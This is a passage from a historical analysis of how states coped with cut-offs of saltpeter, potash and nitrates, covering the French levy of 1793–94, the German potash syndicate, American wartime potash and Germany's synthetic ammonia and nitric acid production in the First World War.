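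Bertrand Barère, the Committee's spokesman, announced the results on July 14, 1794, in a speech that Brunel and Alquier edited as *Rapport du représentant Barère, au nom du comité de salut public* (1982). He counted more than 6,000 workshops. Those in Paris were producing nearly 50,000 French pounds (each about 8 percent heavier than an English pound) of saltpeter every ten days, and the city's established saltpetermen were producing another 40,000. At that rate, Paris alone would have made about 1,600 tons in a year, close to the whole country's output in 1788.

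His national figures are less reliable. He promised 20 million French pounds a year, which he called "nearly ten times" the old production but which would have been about five times the output of 1788. He got that total by multiplying a quota by the number of districts. He put Grenelle's output at 25,000 French pounds of powder a day in one passage and at 12,000 to 15,000 in another. He and Prieur both exaggerated for effect when they described France's earlier imports to the Convention. He said that almost all French saltpeter used to come from India, while Prieur had said seven months earlier that France had imported very little.

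Barère admitted several difficulties. Many districts were slow because they lacked potash, most of which France had imported. The Committee had created a new agency alongside Lavoisier's old one, and the two competed for saltpeter, potash and workers. Professional saltpetermen, who wanted steady work, had no reason to hurry.

### Triumph or short burst?

Many historians count the levy as a success. Cressy writes that French production met the needs of the revolutionary wars, and Bret thinks the reforms since 1775 kept the powder service running through the Revolution without serious disruption. A contributor to *Papers of the First "MINERALKONTOR" International Conference on the History of Chemistry* (1992) argues that the mobilization of scientists became a model for the two world wars. Lord Stanhope told the House of Lords in April 1794 that the French had already made more saltpeter than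 they needed for that year's campaign, but he sympathized with the Revolution, and his words come from Barère's speech.

Frey thinks the emergency collections sustained production only for the first three years of the war, and that the industry then collapsed. He blames Lavoisier's arrest for disrupting the powder works, but Lavoisier had left the agency in 1792, more than a year earlier.

The chemistry would lead one to expect only a short burst of production. Citizens were washing out nitrate that had built up over many years, and the earth then needed time to recover. Barère promised that it would do so "in very little time", but English saltpetermen had normally waited four years before digging the same place again. In Commercy, a district in Lorraine, an official reported that every commune had finished and that he had delivered 17,404 French pounds, but Barère's quota required about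 36,000 a year. The levy also relied on fear and enthusiasm, and Robespierre, the Committee's leading member, fell from power two weeks after the speech. Barère had wanted to concentrate refining and powder making in Paris and close works elsewhere. On August 31 the Grenelle works there exploded, killing hundreds of people.

Even so, France needed gunpowder most in 1794, and its armies did not run out. They won the battle of Fleurus in June and went on to conquer Belgium. The levy gave France time, but the extra output could not last unless nitre beds or imports replaced the saltpeter people had dug up. Frey's word "collapse" may be too strong for what followed, since he also reports that musket powder output under Napoleon reached twice its 1790s level.

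### Did scarcity shape Napoleon's tactics?

Frey argues that the shortage changed how the French fought. During his Italian campaign, which began in 1796, Napoleon repeatedly begged Paris for ammunition and seized saltpeter in Genoa and Tuscany. Frey thinks Napoleon responded by giving most of the powder to his artillery and sending the infantry forward in deep columns, which relied on the bayonet and frightening the enemy. These tactics worked against continental armies between 1806 and 1812 but failed against British infantry, who had ammunition to spare.

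The dates do not fit the argument well. Frey himself traces the columns to French theorists writing before the Revolution, when powder stocks were growing. Napoleon's great successes with columns came when France was making more musket powder than in the 1790s. Massed artillery is also an odd way to save powder, since one cannon shot burns as much as dozens of musket shots.

Military historians have other explanations. John Lynn, in *The Bayonets of the Republic* (1984), found that the French infantry of the early 1790s fought in lines and as skirmishers as well as in columns, depending on the ground and the task. Half-trained men could also move more easily in a column than in a long line. On the British side, Paddy Griffith argues in *Forward into Battle* (1981) that Wellington's infantry usually fired a volley or two at close range and then charged, which does not take much ammunition.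 Frey is more convincing on training. British soldiers regularly practiced with live rounds and French soldiers did not, and powder supplies are a likely reason.

### Speed, cost and quality

Smuggling was faster than home production. By December 1775, fourteen months after the British ban, the Rhode Island merchant John Brown was offering Washington's army a ton of powder, and large French shipments began the next summer. France's levy of 1793 worked almost as quickly, but France started with about 800 saltpeter workshops, trained officials and some of the best chemists in Europe. American households, which had none of these, made very little saltpeter in the same time.

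Smuggled powder was expensive. According to Boston 1775's *John Brown's Gunpowder for Sale* (2018), Brown asked six shillings a pound, 50% more than Washington had paid another supplier in October, and played two buyers off against each other until he got it. At normal exchange rates, that was roughly three times what the French state charged for hunting powder in 1791 and about seven times its price for the cheap powder it sold to merchants. The French prices are in a law printed in the Archives parlementaires.

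The same law set the price of crude saltpeter at 14 sols a pound. Under the levy the state paid citizens 24 sols, but in paper money that had lost about half its value, so the real price had probably not risen much. The larger burdens did not appear in the accounts. People gave up time and firewood, and glassmakers and laundries had to compete with the saltpeter workshops for potash.

Quality was a problem with both smuggling and home production. Washington complained about powder from the new mills in Massachusetts. French powder had a poor reputation before 1775, according to Revolutionary War Journal's *Antoine Lavoisier, Chemist & French Gunpowder Wizard for the American Cause*, although the Americans were glad to have it. Saltpeter from French workshops varied enormously in purity, as Grapí Vilumara explains, and the state paid a fixed price for it. Since the 1780s, chemists had tried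 to develop a purity test that ordinary officials could perform, but with only partial success. Barère's totals for crude saltpeter therefore overstate how much powder France could make.

Smugglers also needed a willing seller. The Americans had France and the Netherlands, two naval powers that wanted to weaken Britain. After 1793 France was at war with Britain, Spain and the Dutch, and by 1801 Britain had also closed the Dutch and Danish trade in Indian saltpeter.

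## Do restrictions and high prices bring on substitutes? Potash and Indian saltpeter

French saltpeter workshops fell behind in 1794 partly for lack of potash. Until the 1860s nearly all potash came from burned wood. German miners then began digging up potassium salts, and factories combined them with Chilean nitrate to make saltpeter without any nitrate-bearing earth. Governments had by then restricted the trade in both potash and Indian saltpeter, but the dates and quantities only partly support the conclusion that these restrictions produced the substitutes.

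### Potash from wood ash

Potash came from heavily forested, thinly populated places, many of which lay around the Baltic in the seventeenth century. Two-thirds of the ships that left the eastern Baltic coast for the west sailed from Riga, and the historian Kotilaine lists ashes among the city's main exports, along with flax, hemp and timber.

Russia's state potash works produced mainly for foreign buyers, and the government tried to make them more efficient and promote their potash abroad, according to *Export-oriented state industry of Russia in Modernizing Process* (Bogatyrev, 2009). When Peter the Great opened most of Russia's foreign trade to private merchants in 1719, he kept potash and tar exports for the state. The monopoly brought in revenue but gave Russia little power over its customers, because any country with enough trees could make potash.

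North American settlers had to clear their land anyway, so the ashes cost them little. According to the Quebec heritage group QAHN, these ashes contained more pure potash than Baltic ashes. Agents went from farm to farm buying the settlers' ashes. A 500-pound barrel of potash was worth $80 to $100, and farmers could sell potash for cash more easily than wheat.

Soapboilers and glassmakers could use soda (sodium carbonate) instead of potash. In 1791 the French chemist Nicolas Leblanc patented a way to make soda from common salt. When the saltpeter levy created a potash shortage, the French government published his method so that other manufacturers could switch to soda. Saltpeter makers still needed potash, because soda would have given them sodium nitrate instead of saltpeter. The shortage helped spread a substitute that Leblanc had already invented in peacetime.

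### Smuggling under Jefferson's embargo

In December 1807 President Thomas Jefferson and Congress banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports, hoping to make Britain and France respect neutral shipping. Potash was one of Vermont's main exports to British Canada. According to VTDigger, a Vermont news site, the law mentioned only "ships and vessels", so Vermonters and their customs officers assumed it did not cover wagons or the timber rafts on Lake Champlain. The government extended the embargo to inland trade in March 1808.

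Farmers then took their potash north on sleds over the frozen lake, and on rafts after the thaw, according to History Today's *Smuggling in the War of 1812*. That August customs men stopped a boat called the *Black Snake*. It carried 100 barrels of potash, according to VTDigger's *Then again Vermonters were bitterly divided over the War of 1812* (2021). The smugglers opened fire and killed three men. Most Vermonters did not smuggle, but many tolerated those who did. Town meetings declared that without the Canadian trade their harvest "becomes useless trash".

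*A "Traitorous and Diabolical Traffic"* (Muller, 1976) finds that trade across the border grew during the embargo, because goods that normally left through Atlantic ports went north instead. British buyers could still get American potash through Montreal and Quebec. Lower Canada, now southern Quebec, had admitted it duty free since 1795 under *An Act for allowing Pot and Pearl ashes to be brought* into the province. In some years, one American trader, Levi Bigelow, had brought in more than 400 barrels for re-export.

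The embargo therefore gave Britain little reason to look for a substitute, but it hurt the farmers who made the potash. Vermont voters turned against Jefferson's party in the 1808 elections. Congress dropped the policy in 1809. Callaway's *The Cost of Being In Between* attributes this to falling government revenue and domestic opposition.

Enforcement on the lake barely improved when the two countries went to war in 1812, even though the United States now had soldiers and gunboats there. The potash trade did slow, which Muller attributes to the general disruption. For goods coming from Canada, Vermont's customs collector, Cornelius Van Ness, devised a legal fiction. A merchant told him about a shipment in advance, and his officers "seized" it, took a bond for its value and left it with the merchant. A court or the Treasury usually canceled the bond later for about what the ordinary duty would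 have been.

### How German potash replaced Indian saltpeter

In the 1850s, miners boring for more common salt at Stassfurt in Prussia struck a bitter layer that they considered worthless and called *Abraumsalz*, salt to be cleared away. According to Boyd's *The American Potash Industry* (1933), the chemist Justus von Liebig showed that it contained potassium. The Prussian government began working the deposit in 1857, and neighboring Anhalt started commercial production in 1862. By the late 1870s the mines were raising about 770,000 tons of crude salts a year, containing some 63,000 tons of potash, measured as the equivalent weight of potassium oxide (K₂O).

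German potassium chloride made conversion saltpeter possible on a large scale. The maker dissolved it in hot water with Chilean nitrate:

NaNO₃ + KCl → KNO₃ + NaCl

All four salts dissolve, so mixing them does not by itself produce saltpeter. The maker separates them by boiling and cooling. Rao, Sudborough and Watson's *The Refining of Crude Saltpetre* lists common salt as the least soluble of the four in boiling water, at 39 grams per 100 grams of water, against 174 for Chilean nitrate and 246 for saltpeter. Common salt therefore crystallizes first as the liquor boils down, and workers remove it.

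The maker then lets the clear liquor cool. At 91°C, 100 grams of water saturated with both salts holds about 218 grams of saltpeter and 39 of common salt. At 20°C, the same water holds about 37 grams of saltpeter and 38 of common salt. Cooling therefore yields roughly 180 grams of saltpeter and about one gram of common salt.

Making one ton of saltpeter takes 0.84 tons of Chilean nitrate and 0.74 tons of potassium chloride, and leaves 0.58 tons of common salt. To replace the 35,000 tons of saltpeter that India exported in 1859, manufacturers would have needed about 29,400 tons of Chilean nitrate and 25,800 tons of potassium chloride. The German potash mines, which mainly served farmers, sold some 418,000 tons of potassium chloride in 1913, after allowing for impurities. About 6 percent of that year's sales would have supplied the potassium chloride needed.

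Britain still ruled Bihar, but buyers now had another source. The table shows what happened to Indian exports, using figures from Rao and colleagues.

| Year | Indian saltpeter exports (tons) |
|---|---|
| 1859 | 35,000 |
| 1894–95 | 24,400 |
| 1902–03 | 18,400 |
| 1907–08 | 18,400 |
| 1913–14 | 13,400 |
| 1916–17 | 26,400 |
| 1920–21 | 12,900 |

Exports fell by 62 percent in 54 years, a slow decline for an industry facing a cheap competitor. Conversion saltpeter was only one cause. From the 1880s armies replaced gunpowder with smokeless powders made with nitric acid, and many mines switched to dynamite, so demand for saltpeter of any origin weakened. The 1859 figure also covers only a single year and may have been unusually high.

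The First World War gives better evidence that German potash had held back Indian saltpeter. When German potash disappeared from the market, Indian saltpeter exports nearly doubled in three years. The number of licenses to make crude saltpeter rose from 31,191 in 1913–14 to 51,830 in 1917–18, and the number of refineries from 327 to 453. By 1920–21 exports had fallen below their prewar level. War demand explains part of the surge, but the surge also shows that an abandoned source can come back quickly if people still know how to work it.

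### Did taxes drive the buyers away?

In the 1860s the government of India made Indian saltpeter more expensive. The Legislative Council of India's *Saltpetre Manufacture Act, 1861*, required makers in the North-Western Provinces, roughly today's Uttar Pradesh, to buy a license every year. A license to make crude saltpeter cost up to 2 rupees, and a license to refine it as well cost up to 100.

The fees were too small to matter much. The makers and refineries licensed in 1913–14 produced 14,740 tons of refined saltpeter. At the highest fees the 1861 act allowed, they would have paid about 6 rupees a ton. Exports in 1916–17 were worth about 400 rupees a ton, and even at half that wartime price the fees would have been 3 percent of the saltpeter's value.

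The act's main purpose was to protect the tax on salt. Refining saltpeter leaves common salt behind, and the refiner had to pay the full salt duty before removing any of it from the works. Anyone who made saltpeter without a license faced a fine of 500 rupees, and up to six months in prison if they didn't pay it. Some refiners got nothing for their salt, and as late as the 1920s a factory at Dindigul in southern India was handing its salt over to the Salt Department to be destroyed.

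India also taxed saltpeter exports. In March 1866 the *Customs Duty on Saltpetre Act, 1866* moved saltpeter to the general export rate of 3 percent, presumably from a higher one. If the earlier duty had been the main reason buyers left, they should have come back after 1866, but exports in 1894–95 were still 30 percent below those of 1859.

The first substitutes also appeared before most of the restrictions. Rao and colleagues date the start of conversion saltpeter to 1860, a year before the licensing act and the *Trent* embargo. In the United States in 1857, Lammot du Pont patented a blasting powder made with sodium nitrate, which was cheaper than Indian saltpeter. He coated the grains with graphite to keep out moisture. This "soda powder" suited miners, who had less need than armies to store powder for years. The du Pont company still needed Indian saltpeter for military powder, so the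 embargo of 1861 could hurt the Union.

Taxes and embargoes probably hastened the switch without causing it. Anyone considering a conversion plant in 1862 had just seen Britain halt saltpeter shipments to the Union. The Indian government had also barred exports except in British ships bound for the United Kingdom, as its Foreign Department's *Prohibitation of the Export of Saltpetre* records. Once the plant was running, a tax cut in Calcutta gave its owner no reason to close it. But without cheap potassium chloride from Stassfurt, the plant would not have been worth building, whatever India charged.

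### The German potash syndicate

Germany now controlled potash at its source more completely than Britain had ever controlled saltpeter. *Our mineral reserves*, a US Geological Survey bulletin from the start of the First World War, reported no known commercial source of potash salts anywhere else. Germany's problem was oversupply. According to Boyd, by 1877 any one of its four working mines could have supplied the whole market.

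The producers agreed in 1879 to limit output and raised the price of carnallite, one of the main potash minerals, by 25 percent, which gave each of them a reason to exceed its limit. In 1883 the Aschersleben mine refused to accept limits on kainite, another potash mineral. That August it produced about 5 percent of the kainite sold, and by the next April it had raised its output by 41 percent. A stronger syndicate with a central sales office followed at the end of the decade, and its members renewed it in 1898, 1901 and 1904. Its high prices attracted new mines, and it had to give each new member a share of the sales.

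The syndicate also worked to increase demand. Its American branch published *The Potash Industry* and sent farmers free booklets such as *Potash Pays* and *Why the Fish Failed*. Boyd accepts the economist George Stocking's view that advertising and farm incomes affected potash sales more than price did. If so, the syndicate could charge more without losing many customers, but it could not sell its surplus by cutting prices.

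The agreement nearly collapsed on the night of June 30, 1909. *Salz- und Kali-Bergwerke*, an entry in a German company handbook, describes how the Aschersleben and Sollstedt mines, both controlled by the Schmidtmann group, sold potash to American buyers outside the syndicate. The mines charged the Americans 7.70 marks for muriate (potassium chloride), when the general market price for the same quantity was up to 14 marks.

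The German parliament responded with the potash law of May 1910, which gave each mine a quota, fixed prices and imposed a charge on anything sold above the quota. For muriate, the charge was 9 marks, which brought the contract price to 16.70 marks, so the Americans would have paid more than buyers who had no contract. In *The American Ambassador to the Secretary of State* (1910), a set of diplomatic papers, US ambassador David Jayne Hill protested that this made the contracts worse than worthless.

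The Germans could point out that the buyers had agreed to pay any government charges. A Prussian minister had also warned parliament in July 1909 that a potash law was likely. Hill told Washington that he believed the warning was meant to deter such contracts, but he doubted the buyers had expected a charge bigger than the price of the goods. Germany offered a partial reduction.

The American government looked for ways to retaliate. According to Adee's *The Acting Secretary of State to the American Ambassador*, the attorney general found that the Germans had formed an "unlawful combination" under cover of the law, and suggested a grand jury investigation and higher tariffs. The syndicate and the buyers settled in May 1911, the New Zealand Times reported in *Potash Dispute Settled* (1911). A cable printed the following January as *Potash Manures* put the buyers' loss at $25 million compared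 with their old contracts.

The law protected the price, but *The Kartell Movement in the German Potash Industry* (Tosdal, 1913) concluded that it had not limited the number of mines. The law covered 68 works in 1910 and 177 shafts by April 1914. Output of crude salts grew from 2.2 million tons in 1898 to 6.9 million in 1909 and 11.6 million in 1913.

In the United States the dispute prompted a search for potash but almost no production. The American public had hardly heard of potash before the dispute, which MacDowell (1915), in *German And Other Sources Of Potash Supply*, calls the "German-American potash war". A congressional report then suggested that kelp off the Pacific coast could yield a million tons of potassium chloride a year. But in 1913 the only potash known to have been made in the country came from wood ash. German potash was too cheap to justify building a plant. American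 buyers paid an average of $72 a ton in 1909, before the law, and $61 in 1913.

### The wartime cut-off

German potash exports stopped early in 1915, according to *Nitrogen its fixation its uses in peace and war*, an article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Germany had banned them, and from March the British blockade would have stopped most cargoes anyway. The United States, still neutral, had only small stocks. The table shows how much potash American producers sold, how much the country imported and the average price, all measured as K₂O.

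| Year | Sales by US producers (tons) | Imports (tons) | Average price per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | almost none | 241,000 | $61 |
| 1915 | 989 | 40,900 | $91 |
| 1916 | 8,820 | 3,850 | $501 |
| 1917 | 29,600 | 2,300 | $468 |
| 1918 | 35,000 | 1,930 | $458 |
| 1919 | 41,500 | 32,900 | $227 |
| 1920 | 37,600 | 192,000 | $192 |
| 1921 | 4,000 | 66,400 | $131 |
| 1922 | 10,300 | 179,000 | $63 |

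The average price in 1916 was eight times that of 1913. Some sales went higher, and the USGS's *Our Mineral Supplies* reports $5 or $6 for a quantity that had normally cost 50 to 75 cents. A *Time* essay, *Trump's Tariffs May Risk U.S. Access to This Critical Mineral*, says the price rose fifteenfold, which is more than either set of figures supports.

At these prices people tried to get potash from many sources. *The American Potash Industry and Its Problems* (Teeple 1921) lists salt lakes in Nebraska, Utah and California, Pacific kelp, dust from cement kilns and blast furnaces, waste from distilleries and sugar factories, several kinds of rock, and wood ashes from Michigan. More than 120 plants were operating in 1918. They made over 54,000 American tons of potash, around a fifth of what the country normally used, but could not sell it all that year. About 70 percent of American potash came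 from the salt lakes.

Production rose quickly, from almost nothing to a fifth of normal supply in under four years, but it took a price eight times higher. Farmers, who had used more than 90 percent of the potash, mostly went without. Industry's share of prewar consumption was at most about 24,000 tons, so from 1917 the new plants could in principle have met the needs of every maker of explosives, glass and chemicals. The case fits Mancur Olson's argument about wartime shortages well, since the country gave up most of its potash and kept fighting.

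The farmers' losses are hard to measure. Boyd quotes a 1927 report to an economic conference in Geneva, which said that in 1917 and 1918 "enormous amounts of vegetables reached the market in a rotten condition" for lack of potash. The sandy soils of the South, where farmers grew cotton, tobacco and citrus fruit, needed potash most. But farmers lacked other things besides potash in those years, and the United States still shipped large amounts of food to its allies.

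### Why the emergency plants closed

The new industry could not survive without wartime prices. According to the newspaper report *Surplus Supplies in the United States*, Nebraska producers had at least 100,000 tons of unsold potash products by June 1919 because buyers were waiting for the mines of Alsace to reopen. Only 43 plants reported any production in 1920. Boyd counts 288 wartime plants, far more than Teeple does, and says two outlasted the fall in prices.

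Teeple ran the largest, at Searles Lake in California, and his account shows why the plants could not simply cut their costs. The lake's brine was less than 5 percent potassium chloride, so even with perfect recovery the plant had to burn expensive oil to evaporate 14 pounds of water for each pound of product. Much of the potassium crystallized too early, as an unwanted double salt with sodium. The product also contained borax, which may have damaged crops during the war.

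The brine foamed so badly that it carried potash out of the evaporators. Teeple's chemists traced the foam to resins and soapy compounds washed into the lake from creosote bushes. By 1921 they had stopped the foaming and raised the product's purity from under 70 percent to more than 92. But it still cost over $1.00 to produce the amount of potash that German mines had sold for 75 cents before the war.

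Teeple asked for about three years of government protection, after which he thought Searles Lake could compete with anyone. He stood to gain from it, though his plant did survive. Farmers wanted cheap fertilizer, and Congress left potash duty-free in the 1922 tariff. That year the average price was back to $63.

### From the Franco-German cartel to New Mexico

Germany lost its monopoly when the peace settlement returned Alsace, with its potash mines, to France. For a few years French and German sellers competed, but in 1924 they began dividing the American market between them. The average American price rose from $60 a ton in 1924 to $78 in 1927. A critic quoted by Time said that a later pact had added nearly $1 million to the American potash bill. The German syndicate's agent in the United States answered that it had kept prices as low as costs allowed and "has never restricted potash production".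 The claim about production is hard to believe, given the syndicate's use of quotas since 1879.

By then the American government was looking for potash that could compete with Germany's in peacetime. Boyd says the government's only reason was to avoid another embargo. In 1925 people drilling for oil near Carlsbad, New Mexico, struck a rich potash deposit, and the following year Congress paid for more exploration. The first mine there began shipping in 1931. New Mexico's potash lay in solid beds, like Germany's, so its producers did not have to boil down lake water to get it.

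| Year | Sales by US producers (tons) | Imports (tons) | Average price per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 44,900 | 221,000 | $78 |
| 1931 | 57,900 | 195,000 | $78 |
| 1933 | 126,000 | 156,000 | $61 |
| 1936 | 202,000 | 192,000 | $49 |
| 1938 | 260,000 | 176,000 | $52 |
| 1940 | 357,000 | 108,000 | $34 |
| 1942 | 618,000 | 3,950 | $34 |

American producers had outsold imports from 1916 to 1919, but only because so little potash was coming in. In 1936, 21 years after the cut-off, they outsold imports while European potash was freely on sale. The European cartel fought for its share, and Time's *Potash Politics* reports price cuts of 50 cents to $1.75 a ton on three important grades. When war stopped most imports again in the early 1940s, American farmers had more potash than ever, at little more than half the 1913 price.

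The cut-off of 1915 thus led to a lasting substitute, but only after a failed first attempt and a lucky find in an oil well. The government also had to keep looking for potash through a decade of cheap imports, whereas most private firms had given up as soon as the price fell.

American independence from foreign potash did not last. Large Canadian mines later undersold those in New Mexico, and in 2006 the United States imported about four times as much potash as it produced. Mining Weekly's *Germany sees US as vulnerable to squeeze on potash supplies* (2026) reports that potash has come up again as a possible way to pressure Washington. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in spring 2026 that his government would not use energy or critical minerals as leverage in trade talks with the United States.

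## How fast can a cut-off state replace an input? Nitrates, 1880 to 1939

After imports were cut off in 1915, American potash producers took 21 years to outsell them in peacetime. Germany lost a more urgent input during the First World War, Chilean nitrate, and within nine months it was making nitric acid for explosives from coal, air and water. Its chemists had started working on the problem about a decade earlier, mainly to make nitrogen fertilizer, most of which the industrial world then bought from Chile.

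### Chile's monopoly and its tax

Chile defeated Peru and Bolivia in the War of the Pacific (1879 to 1884) and annexed the parts of the Atacama Desert that held the only sodium nitrate worth mining. In the 1890s Chile supplied almost four-fifths of the nitrogen the world used, according to Bastias Saavedra's *Nitrate* (2014). The government left production to private firms, most of them foreign at first, and taxed their exports. *Quasi-experiments in Competition and Public Policy* (Carrera Galleguillos, 2020) puts the duty at about £2.54 a ton, including a smaller tax on iodine, a by-product. From 1885 to 1914 the duty brought in 45 percent of tax revenue on average. *Does the case of the Chilean nitrate boom support activist or deterministic interpretations ...* (Harris, 2024) cites 60 percent of state income by 1915. Chilean nitrate is about 15.5 percent nitrogen, so the duty came to about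 £16 per ton of nitrogen.

The largest firm had only 6.4 percent of the market in 1901. Five times between 1884 and 1909, the firms formed cartels by signing public contracts to limit output, usually on condition that producers of at least 95 percent of Chile's nitrate joined. The government allowed the cartels because Chile had few nitrate consumers of its own to protect. Carrera Galleguillos finds from monthly records that about nine new plants a year opened while a cartel was in force, compared with five a year under competition. These new plants were about a third less productive than those that opened in competitive years. He estimates that the existing members of the 1901 cartel would have earned about 40 percent more without the new entrants. The rules for sharing out the market also raised production costs by about 10 percent in the second cartel and 20 percent in the third.

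The German potash syndicate had the same trouble with new mines. Rogers (1918), in *The Chilean Nitrate Industry*, thought potash was perhaps the only natural monopoly comparable to Chile's. But potash buyers had almost no other supplier, while nitrate buyers could use the ammonia that gasworks and coke ovens gave off as a by-product. As industrial countries used more coal, Chile's share of world nitrogen shrank. By 1913 Chile supplied little more than half, although its exports had never been larger and synthetic ammonia had barely reached the market.

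Chilean producers did little about this. Output per worker fell by 20 percent between 1894 and 1920, according to figures Harris takes from the historian Thomas O'Brien, and the works went on using a refining method that comparable industries had dropped. O'Brien blames the cartels, which kept inefficient plants profitable.

### The cut-off of 1914

Germany was Chile's largest customer. The table shows Germany's nitrogen consumption in 1913. The figures come from a 1919 German newspaper report quoted in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* (Travis, 2015).

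| Source | Product (tons) | Nitrogen (tons) | Share of nitrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chilean nitrate | 750,000 | 116,000 | 52% |
| Ammonium sulfate from gasworks and coke ovens | 460,000 | 92,000 | 41% |
| Calcium cyanamide | 30,000 | 6,000 | 3% |
| Norwegian nitrate | 35,000 | 4,500 | 2% |
| Ammonium sulfate from synthetic ammonia | 20,000 | 4,000 | 2% |

The last figure is too high. Germany's one synthetic ammonia plant opened that September, and even at 30 tons of ammonia a day it could have made at most about 13,000 tons of ammonium sulfate by the end of the year.

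The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald warned in 1903 that a country that could close Chile's few nitrate ports would leave its enemy almost unable to fight. The German army made no preparations, because it expected to beat France in weeks. After that plan failed at the Marne in September 1914, an official review found that nitrate would run out. Carl Bosch, who ran the nitrogen work at the chemical company BASF, had to explain to senior officers that explosives required nitric acid, which was made from Chilean nitrate.

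Germany gained a little time by luck. The retreating Belgian army left more than 20,000 tons of Chilean nitrate at Antwerp, and the chemist Fritz Haber, then advising the War Ministry, believed there were about 14,000 tons elsewhere in the country. Explosives production alone used 20,000 tons in November. At that rate, the two stocks together would have lasted about seven weeks.

On November 1 a German squadron under Maximilian von Spee defeated a British one at Coronel, off the Chilean coast. On December 8 the British sank most of Spee's ships near the Falkland Islands. Travis dates the end of Germany's direct supply to the second battle, but the trade had practically stopped in August, because a cargo took about three months to reach Hamburg and the Royal Navy could also intercept ships as they approached the North Sea. Coronel mattered more to the Allies, who had no substitute ready for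 Chilean nitrate. For five weeks Spee could cut off their supply, and according to Bastias Saavedra his squadron did interrupt shipments.

### Getting nitrogen from the air

Air is mostly nitrogen, but the two atoms in each nitrogen molecule hold together so tightly that plants cannot use it and most chemicals do not react with it. In the 1890s chemists began looking for a way to split the molecule. Travis attributes the search to Chile's nitrate monopoly and the fear that its deposits would run out. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes predicted famine unless chemists found a way. Estimates of how long the deposits would last ranged from twenty years to more than a century.

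Norway was the first country to make nitrates from air. From 1905, the company that became Norsk Hydro blew air through a two-meter disc-shaped electric arc, which combined some of the nitrogen with oxygen. The resulting gas was only 2 to 3 percent nitric oxide, so the method required enormous amounts of cheap hydroelectric power, which Germany did not have.

The cyanamide process needed less. Workers heated calcium carbide, which they made from coal and lime in an electric furnace, to 1,000°C or more in pure nitrogen. (Adding calcium chloride later brought the temperature down to between 700 and 800°C.) The product, calcium cyanamide, was a grey-black clinker that farmers could spread on fields. Steam turned it into ammonia:

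CaC₂ + N₂ → CaCN₂ + C

CaCN₂ + 3 H₂O → CaCO₃ + 2 NH₃

Germany was making about 30,000 tons of cyanamide a year in 1914. The equipment was simple and the process was well tested, so the government could order more cyanamide immediately.

The third method combines nitrogen directly with hydrogen:

N₂ + 3 H₂ → 2 NH₃

The reaction gives off heat, so ammonia is stable when cool and breaks up when hot. But at low temperatures the gases react far too slowly to be useful. Haber got a yield of 0.005 percent at 1,000°C and ordinary pressure, and a rival, Walther Nernst, argued that even that figure was too high. The dispute led Haber to try high pressure.

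Pressure helps because four volumes of gas become two. At any given temperature the reaction settles where this ratio of pressures reaches a fixed value:

K = p(NH₃)² / [p(N₂) × p(H₂)³]

Raising the pressure 200-fold multiplies the top of the fraction by 200² and the bottom by 200⁴, so more ammonia has to form before the ratio returns to K. While ammonia is a small part of the mixture, its share rises almost in proportion to the pressure. At 600°C it is about 0.05 percent at atmospheric pressure and about 8 percent at 200 atmospheres. Haber and his English assistant, Robert Le Rossignol, built a steel apparatus that cooled the gas, drew off the ammonia as a liquid and recirculated the rest, so a low yield on each pass did not matter much.

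They showed it to BASF on July 1, 1909. A bolt gave way under the pressure and Bosch left before it was repaired, but two colleagues stayed and saw ammonia drip out the next day. The apparatus was less than a meter high. Its best catalyst, the substance that makes the gases react quickly, was osmium. BASF bought 100 grams, which was probably most of the world's supply. Alwin Mittasch at BASF ran more than 2,000 tests before settling on iron with small amounts of other substances added.

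The steel converter was as difficult to develop as the catalyst. Hot hydrogen under pressure seeped into its walls, removed carbon from the steel and made it brittle. The engineers expected explosions, so they encased their test converters in concrete. In February 1911 Bosch solved the problem with a double-walled converter. The inner wall was soft iron, which has little carbon to lose, and it let hydrogen leak through slowly. The strong outer wall had small holes that let the leaked gas escape before it could do damage. BASF opened its plant at Oppau, near Ludwigshafen, on September 9, 1913. It made 20 tons of ammonia a day, all for fertilizer.

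### Turning ammonia into acid

Explosives factories needed concentrated nitric acid, and making it from ammonia took three more reactions:

4 NH₃ + 5 O₂ → 4 NO + 6 H₂O

2 NO + O₂ → 2 NO₂

3 NO₂ + H₂O → 2 HNO₃ + NO

Ostwald had patented a way of oxidizing ammonia to nitric acid over platinum, but the one large German plant that used it produced only 1,495 tons of acid in all of 1911. In late 1914 the army wanted about 12,000 tons of TNT a month, which takes at least 10,000 tons of acid to make.

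The bottleneck was therefore converting ammonia into nitric acid. Before the war, gasworks and coke ovens supplied about 7,700 tons of nitrogen a month, more than twice what explosives production used in November 1914, but nearly all of it was in the form of ammonia. The owners of the Ostwald plant offered to build twenty more, which together would have produced the equivalent of 6,000 tons of Chilean nitrate a month, less than a third of what was required.

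The war also cut Germany off from platinum, which came from Russia. Mittasch had found a catalyst of iron and bismuth that could replace it. With this catalyst available, Bosch promised in October 1914 to supply the army from the following March or April. BASF and the government signed a contract in January that included a subsidy of 6 million marks. BASF began making concentrated acid in May, a month or two late. Until then Germany relied on its stocks and on acid that the Hoechst dye company made from cyanamide.

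### How long the replacement took

The table gives need, stock and output in tons of nitrogen, using mostly Travis's figures. The conversions assume that nitrate is 15.5 percent nitrogen, cyanamide 20 percent and ammonia 82 percent.

| Date | Need, stock or output | Nitrogen (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Need: Chilean nitrate for all uses | 9,700 a month |
| September 1913 | Output: Oppau opens | 500 a month |
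| November 1914 | Need: explosives | 3,100 a month |
| Late 1914 | Stock: about 34,000 tons of nitrate | 5,300 in all |
| January 1916 | Output: Oppau, 80 tons of ammonia a day | 2,000 a month |
| Early 1917 | Output: Oppau, 250 tons a day | 6,300 a month |
| April 1917 | Output: Leuna's initial capacity | 2,500 a month |
| Autumn 1918 | Output: Oppau and Leuna, 650 tons a day | 16,300 a month |
| Autumn 1918 | Output: cyanamide | 10,000 a month |

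BASF built a second synthetic ammonia plant at Leuna, in central Germany, out of range of the French aircraft that had bombed Oppau. Construction began on May 19, 1916, and the first tank cars of ammonia left on April 27, 1917, just over eleven months later. The later figures are for the plants running at full capacity. Actual annual output was lower because shortages of coal and electricity often limited production.

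The lead time depends on what counts as replacement. Keeping the army supplied took about nine months, from August 1914 to May 1915. Replacing all the nitrogen Germany had bought from Chile took two years and eight or nine months, until the spring of 1917, when Oppau and Leuna together came close to the prewar import figure and cyanamide made up the difference.

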